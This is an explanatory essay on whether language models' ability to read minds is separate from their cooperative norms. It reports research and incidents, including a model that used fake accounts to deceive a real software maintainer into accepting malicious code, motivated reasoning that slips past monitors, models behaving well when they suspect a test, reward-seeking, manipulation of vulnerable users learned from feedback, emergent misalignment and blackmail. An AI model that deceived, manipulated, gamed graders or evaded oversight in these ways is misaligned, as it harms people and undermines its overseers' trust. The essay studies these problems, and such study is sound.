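A player may seem kind when it cooperates only because it hasn't noticed that it would gain from betrayal, and it may stop cooperating as it gets better at the game. The foundation wrote that models were not yet very strategic or goal-oriented. This is no longer true of the leading models, so their cooperation is less likely to be an oversight. But the foundation's last concern, that models behave differently when they recognize a test, has become more serious.

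The foundation recommends measuring the properties that make up cooperative behaviour separately, and finding out which lead to good results. These properties include mindreading, deception, normative competence and norm compliance. The foundation also distinguishes the ability to deceive from the tendency to do so. Similarly, it distinguishes following a norm to avoid the consequences of breaking it from following it without weighing those consequences.

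In one experiment, outcomes were more sustainable when models considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did. This takes reasoning about consequences but no insight into any particular mind, so a model could become better at cooperating without improving at mindreading.

### Fake accounts and a real maintainer

In July 2026, a language model tried to deceive a real person, though nobody had asked it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a software project outside the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

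The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Out-Law, AISI said it had never seen a model, unprompted, deceive a real person this severely in the real world. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

Claude Mythos 5 used norms skilfully while pushing malicious code on developers through fake accounts. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the model received a warning about the code, it replied that the warning wasn't fair. According to *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026), it called problems a reviewer had found an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them.

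In Andrews's examples, people who make an excuse then have to act consistently with it, but Mythos 5 made an excuse and kept doing what it had apologized for. It had evidently learned how people restore trust after a mistake, and this made it better at deceiving.

It is less clear how much the attempt depended on mindreading. Someone who invents several people to support a request is relying on the maintainer to be swayed by the number of supporters, but the training text contains many accounts of such tricks, so the model may have repeated a familiar tactic. Nobody measured what it had inferred about this maintainer. The attempt certainly required planning and persistence, and XenoSpectrum reports that the model continued until it reached the limit on how much text it could process.

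#### The conditions of the test

AISI had made the test unusually permissive. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had access to the real internet and ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its generally released models. In nine of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. XenoSpectrum reports that AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs of seven models, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

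Cyber Daily reports that some of the tasks also had no apparent solution because AISI had misconfigured them, and that AISI thinks this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The testers had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

These conditions make the incident a poor guide to how often a model on general release would behave this way. They explain less about the model's norms, because turning off a safeguard makes it easier for a model to deceive people without giving it a reason to. The nature of the exercise may matter more, since tricking the target can be part of a hacking exercise, just as it is part of the hiding games that psychologists play with children. Mythos 5 may have had no difficulty with the norm against deceiving people in general, and instead have failed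 to limit its deception to those taking part in the exercise.

### Telling the model that its target is real

Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". In August, AISI's researchers did not yet know when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). If it sincerely took the maintainer for a fictional character, it was mistaken about whether there was a person to deceive, and its norms might still have been good.

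In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this by replaying the incident in a simulation. A long task produces more text than a model can take in at once, so the software periodically replaces the record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements or hints that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

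They then replayed the task with each version of the summary. In some replays, they let the model continue for up to 50 steps. In others, they asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the exercise.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would do harm and was out of scope, but it continued the attack in every replay the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

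The order not to attack thus stopped the model in 22 of 25 replays, whereas the facts about the maintainer had stopped it in none. The model did not derive a prohibition from its own judgement that a real person would suffer. Without the order, it knew the norm but did not follow it, like the care home thief.

#### What the model was thinking

The comparison with a thief may make the model seem more calculating than it was. Järviniemi and colleagues read the reasoning that models wrote as they worked. Depending on the model, it considered real harm at all in 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked. When it did, it often added that the people or systems were simulated.

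Mythos 5 often supported this claim with bad arguments. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers use such assistants too, so the file was not evidence either way. The researchers found 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

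Mythos 5 used these arguments more often than the same company's less capable models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The longer it worked on the task, the more likely it was to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support this. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favors the conclusion that lets it finish its task when it weighs the evidence.

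People do something similar. A man selling a faulty car may persuade himself that the buyer must have noticed the noise it makes, which lets him still think of himself as honest. If Mythos 5 worked this way, its aim affected its mindreading as well as how it used the results. That would fit poorly with the tool view, which treats prediction and purpose as separate.

The result also fits Heyes's observation that explicit norms often have little influence on behaviour. A long task may not bring the norm to mind as a direct question does. XenoSpectrum reports that recognizing harm early reduced attacks but that attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The knowledge may therefore have some effect if it comes up before a model has settled on a plan.

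The apparent gap between what the models said and what they did depends on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models in the replays frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. When the question was whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in only three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. All of this evidence comes from cybersecurity tasks, and from reasoning that may not fully reflect how a model reached its decisions.

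Motivated reasoning also makes misconduct harder to catch. Anthropic had analysed a similar incident of its own involving Mythos 5. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, the company concluded that its software for reviewing such records would probably not have flagged the behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Why newer models attacked less

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through them to find out whether the incident was a one-off. Each model had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts, but could attack outsiders instead. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason stated in its reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

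| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not going through with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
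| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but apparently for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected an attack to fail, which isn't evidence of a cooperative norm. A more capable model with the same attitude would find fewer obstacles. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8, and why OpenAI's two newer models attacked more often than GPT-5.5.

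More skilled models don't always attack more, however, since Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked. The skill is also mostly in hacking and planning. None of these comparisons isolates mindreading, so they can't show whether a better mindreader is more likely to exploit people.

XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed to the newer models' better results, while AISI can't rule out that the models were careful because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of the simulated exercises that its conduct might be being tested, and the newer Anthropic models did this much more often.

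Models' awareness of being tested is still growing. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's estimates of how often a model internally treats a situation as a test and lets this affect a real choice. The estimates are 32% of test conversations for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how much this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction.

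A model can recognize a test by working out what the people who set the task want to learn, which is a kind of mindreading. As models get better at this, their good behaviour in tests becomes weaker evidence that they are committed to cooperative norms, as with the car seller who suspects a test.

Bad behaviour in tests is hard to interpret too. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that the responses it was getting were fabricated. This was true, so it may have attacked only because it believed nobody could get hurt. But Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when the target was a real person. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation.

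## What training after pretraining does to skill and norms

Developers can change a model's conduct after pretraining and then check whether its mindreading has changed too. If a model became more honest or more callous but still read people equally well, the skill and the norms would be separable in models, as the tool view predicts, even if they are not separable in children.

### Training on human ratings

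The usual procedure for training on human ratings has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a paid rater picks the better one.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, it predicts that 73% of raters will prefer A.
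3. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from how it wrote before.

The third step is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward here is predicted approval, which is only a rough guide to whether the answer helped anyone.

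Suppose people send a model their short stories and rate its comments with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Eighty percent want criticism and 20% want praise. Each group gives a thumbs up to 90% of the comments of the kind it wants and 30% of the other kind. A model that always gives honest criticism gets a thumbs up 78% of the time, and one that always gives praise gets a thumbs up 42% of the time. A model that works out what each writer wants and supplies it gets a thumbs up 90% of the time.

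The extra 12 points come entirely from flattering the writers who want praise. But the same insight into what writers want would also help an honest model, which could criticize a nervous writer more gently and earn more approval. Training on approval rewards both uses of mindreading without distinguishing between them.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a model on ratings from users instead of paid raters. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and trained it over several rounds on ratings of its replies. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

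In one setting, a user asked for help booking a ticket, but the booking software returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

Another setting depended more on reading people. Users told a chatbot therapist about temptations such as taking drugs or stealing. Some had a background that suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and they gave it good ratings when it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the model learned to recognize and encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. A random sample of 20 conversations would have had a two in three chance of including none of these users.

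The safeguards worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training improved the model's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced the harm. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. When the researchers let the model reason in private, it often made excuses for whatever the training had rewarded. They called this motivated reasoning, the term Järviniemi and colleagues later used for Mythos 5.

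Williams and colleagues used invented ratings in this experiment, and the backgrounds made the gullible users easy to spot. They also didn't test whether the model got better at mindreading in general. Still, they showed that training on ratings can teach a model to use what it notices about vulnerable people against them, even if nobody intends it.

Later work suggests that much depends on how developers design the reward. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models and find their hidden faults. The model learned to manufacture alarming findings when the reward depended on how worrying they looked. When it was instead rewarded for finding a planted fault, it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established, and its questioning became aggressive and manipulative.

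The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and made half of the training cases harmless. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it rarely accused a harmless model. The auditor still had to draw out what another system was hiding, so the better reward changed how it used this skill without removing it.

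### Learning what the grader wants

Developers also train models with automated graders, such as a program that checks whether code passes its tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

A model can be reward-seeking without reward-hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) describes a model that could rig the tests for its code but decides not to because a grader would probably notice. This model resembles the selfish car seller who is honest only because word would get around.

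A reward-seeking model acts just like one that shares its developers' aims as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a coding task.

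The researchers did this with two versions of OpenAI's o3, one saved early and the other late in a long run of reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
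| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could keep a promise, and did so 91% of the time when it believed honesty would earn a reward. It complied with the norm without being committed to it. Before it read any of the documents, it broke the promise about as often as the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing.

In 14 coding tests, Højmark and colleagues used documents to teach models that the grader and another authority preferred different programming styles. As training went on, the models sided more with the grader. Their choices changed comparatively little when the documents described a disagreement between two authorities who weren't grading, so more obedience to documents in general can't explain the change.

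The effect may not be universal. During a training course, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*). One attempt with a different model doesn't refute the original result, but it suggests that reward-seeking depends on the model or on how developers train it.

Working out what a grader will reward is similar to mindreading, and it is mindreading when the grader is a person. Reward-seeking therefore shows how training could make a model better at this while weakening its commitment to norms. But Højmark and colleagues supplied the model's beliefs about the grader and measured what it did with them. They didn't test whether the late version was better at forming such beliefs itself.

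### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

A habit can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 10% of its attempts at a task. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the others succeed 50% of the time. If training reinforces each kind of attempt in proportion to its successes, the share of attempts that involve thinking about the grader rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.45), or about 11.8%. If the advantage stays the same, the share reaches about half after 12 rounds.

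This is a simple case of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection:

change in how common a trait is = covariance of trait and reward / average reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a simulation that rewarded only the quality of a model's actions. Traits that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and those that tended to accompany bad actions became rarer. A trait that never appeared could not spread.

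*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring such pressures and tests it on several models and reinforcement learning setups.

An earlier forum post, *Physics of RL*, proposed that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and used a toy model to explain why. A model that trains on 100 kinds of task can practise a trick for one kind of puzzle only on that puzzle, but every task lets it practise working out what the grader will check, and what it learns from one task may help with the others. In the toy model, even a habit that is very rare at the start takes over if the training is varied enough.

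This result assumes that thinking about the grader helps on average, and that the habit carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. The post describes several of its assumptions as unrealistic and calls for experiments to test them. A reader added that arithmetic also carries over between tasks without being reward-seeking. On this reasoning, varied training favours any general habit that earns rewards, which could include honesty if graders rewarded it on most tasks and could usually detect a lie.

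### When bad conduct spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues further trained models on insecure code, which has flaws that an attacker could exploit. The models began to behave badly in conversations unrelated to programming. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), the discovery was an accident. Researchers now call it "emergent misalignment" when training on one narrow kind of bad conduct leads to bad conduct in unrelated areas.

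*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the effect in Llama-3.3-70B, a larger open model, after training on risky financial material. The training raised the share of the model's answers to a set of test questions that counted as misaligned from 0% to 40.7%, and lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The researchers then identified a pattern in the original model's internal activity that corresponded to honesty, and added it to the misaligned model's activity while that model wrote. With one version of this method, the misaligned model's honesty score rose to 79.4%, higher than before the bad training, and the share of its answers that were misaligned fell to 24.2%. Apparently, the misaligned model still represented honesty much as the original did but relied on that representation less, so it kept its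 norm knowledge while its norm compliance fell.

A model might also give worse answers because the training has made it less capable. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately from capability. All the models became less coherent and some became less capable, though these losses did not seem to account for the bad behaviour. The same problem would arise in a study of mindreading, because a model that misjudges how a grieving user feels can be cruel by mistake.

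### A thin layer or a character

Emergent misalignment bears on whether a model's norms are a thin layer that post-training adds on top of its skills, or connected parts of a character that the model learned from text. If they are parts of a character, changing one would change the rest.

Good conduct is often easy to remove, which supports the view that it is a thin layer. The model trained by Williams and colleagues lost much of its earlier safety training within a few rounds. In the trading company experiment, 164 contrary examples were enough to make a model stop following its charter.

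However, if the layer consisted of separate rules, training on bad financial advice should damage only the rules about financial advice. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that it is easier to make a model misbehave broadly than on a single task. This makes sense if the model learned from text that people who give reckless advice tend to have other faults. Training on reckless advice would then make it imitate that kind of person, including the other faults.

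The damage is uneven, though, and where it appears seems to depend partly on what the model has already learned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before the bad training, and could use it to predict how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards.

Good conduct can spread in the same way. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. The model outperformed an ordinarily trained one on 44 of 53 other tests of conduct and did significantly worse on three.

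In a stricter experiment, the added conversations were all about health, yet the model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The reward changed the model's conduct, and reading about ethically difficult situations can't explain the gains. Another model had the same kind of mixed conversations as in the first experiment but was rewarded only for general helpfulness, and it did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests.

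This training also made bad conduct less likely to spread from one area to others. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained two models to give bad medical advice and compared their scores before and after, on scales from 0 to 1. A model that had not yet had reinforcement learning lost 0.35 on a health test and 0.36 on a general test of misalignment. The model that had learned the good traits lost nearly as much on the health test (0.31) but only 0.08 on the general one, so it learned to give bad medical advice without becoming much worse in other ways. But the comparison can't show whether the good traits protected it or whether any long period of reinforcement learning would have done so.

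A model's good habits seem only loosely connected. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared many OpenAI models and found that scores on different tests of conduct were weakly correlated, with an average correlation of 0.11. That is more than chance would produce, but far less than we would expect if a single good or bad character determined all the scores.

Models can also pick up habits that their training examples don't obviously contain. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) investigates why removing examples of an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. Developers often train one model on examples written by another, called the teacher. In a contrived test, some models trained this way resorted to blackmail. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of requests with another model's answers removed this behaviour, but deleting those requests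 and their answers from the training data did not. The examples may have conveyed the teacher's character, but that is one of seven possible explanations Engels and Nanda list.

The two accounts are compatible. A model's norms may be consistent within a character, while a small amount of training can switch the model to a different character. That would explain why bad conduct is easy to induce and spreads quickly. Mindreading would also be largely separate from the norms, because a base model has to predict what many different characters would notice about other people.

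### Whether mindreading stays the same

The closest study to a direct test of this conclusion is about refusals. In *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) took three small models that had learned in post-training to refuse harmful requests. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find the pattern behind its refusals. When they removed this pattern as the model ran, it answered the harmful requests too.

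The models' scores on three mindreading tests did not change significantly. The largest change was a drop of about four percentage points on one test (p = 0.063), so a small loss is still possible. The models became much more likely to describe themselves as conscious, so the intervention was strong enough to change other behaviour.

So one part of a model's good conduct can disappear while its mindreading stays about the same. But refusing to explain how to make a bomb is only a small part of cooperation. A model could lose its refusals and still be honest with its users, and the study didn't test these models for honesty. No study seems to have measured mindreading before and after emergent misalignment, which changes conduct much more broadly.

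Researchers can also change the skill and see how conduct changes. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve models' mindreading, which worked as long as the training questions had no shortcuts that let a model answer without thinking about minds. The improvement carried over to other sets of mindreading questions. But the study tested the models on reasoning questions, so it can't show whether they became more helpful or more deceptive. In a study of three-year-olds, Ding and colleagues both changed the skill and looked at the effect on conduct.

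A more precise method would be to weaken a model's internal representation of other people's beliefs and then check whether it still told the truth and kept its promises. If it did, its honesty would not depend on knowing what other people believe. If it became less honest, the result would be harder to interpret, because a model that can't tell what a user believes will also fail to correct the user's mistakes.

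Post-training may also improve mindreading. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) describes a study by van Duijn and colleagues in which models with post-training did better than children on a series of mindreading tasks, while base models did not. Most of the models also differed in size or design, so post-training may not have caused the difference. If it did, one possible reason is that post-training teaches models to converse cooperatively, as people do, by saying what is relevant and as much as the listener needs. Models would then acquire some of the skill along with some of the norms, which would fit the view that the two are learned together.

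### Better conduct and suspected tests

Models have become more capable and, by many measures, better behaved. Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores for beneficial traits rose from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking, though accepting correction remained a relative weakness. In Järviniemi and colleagues' simulations of the UK AI Security Institute incident, Anthropic's newer models almost never attacked outsiders.

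These results are less reassuring because models can sometimes recognize tests. Højmark and colleagues found that some models noticed when a task was meant to reveal reward-seeking. One model reasoned that it should do what users wanted because the graders would reward that. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 likewise treated a conflict between users and a grader as a test, and wrote the code in the style users preferred. A test that simply states the grader's preference may therefore make a reward-seeker look as if it cares about users.

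This makes a long record of good conduct less informative. Suppose a reward-seeker behaves well whenever it recognizes a test and half the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 40% of tests, it will pass 70% of them and have about a 3% chance of passing ten in a row. If it recognizes 90%, it will pass 95% and have about a 60% chance of passing ten in a row.

Further training may not fix a reward-seeker's misbehaviour, because the model may only learn what graders check for in the situation where it misbehaved. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training against misbehaviour carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

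Their own method avoids part of the difficulty because it changes a model's beliefs about its graders through training and doesn't mention the graders' preferences in the test. Researchers could apply it to the models that Jagadeesh and colleagues trained to be truthful and fair. If such a model kept its promises whether it believed graders rewarded or punished honesty, that would be much better evidence of commitment to norms than a high score on an ordinary test.
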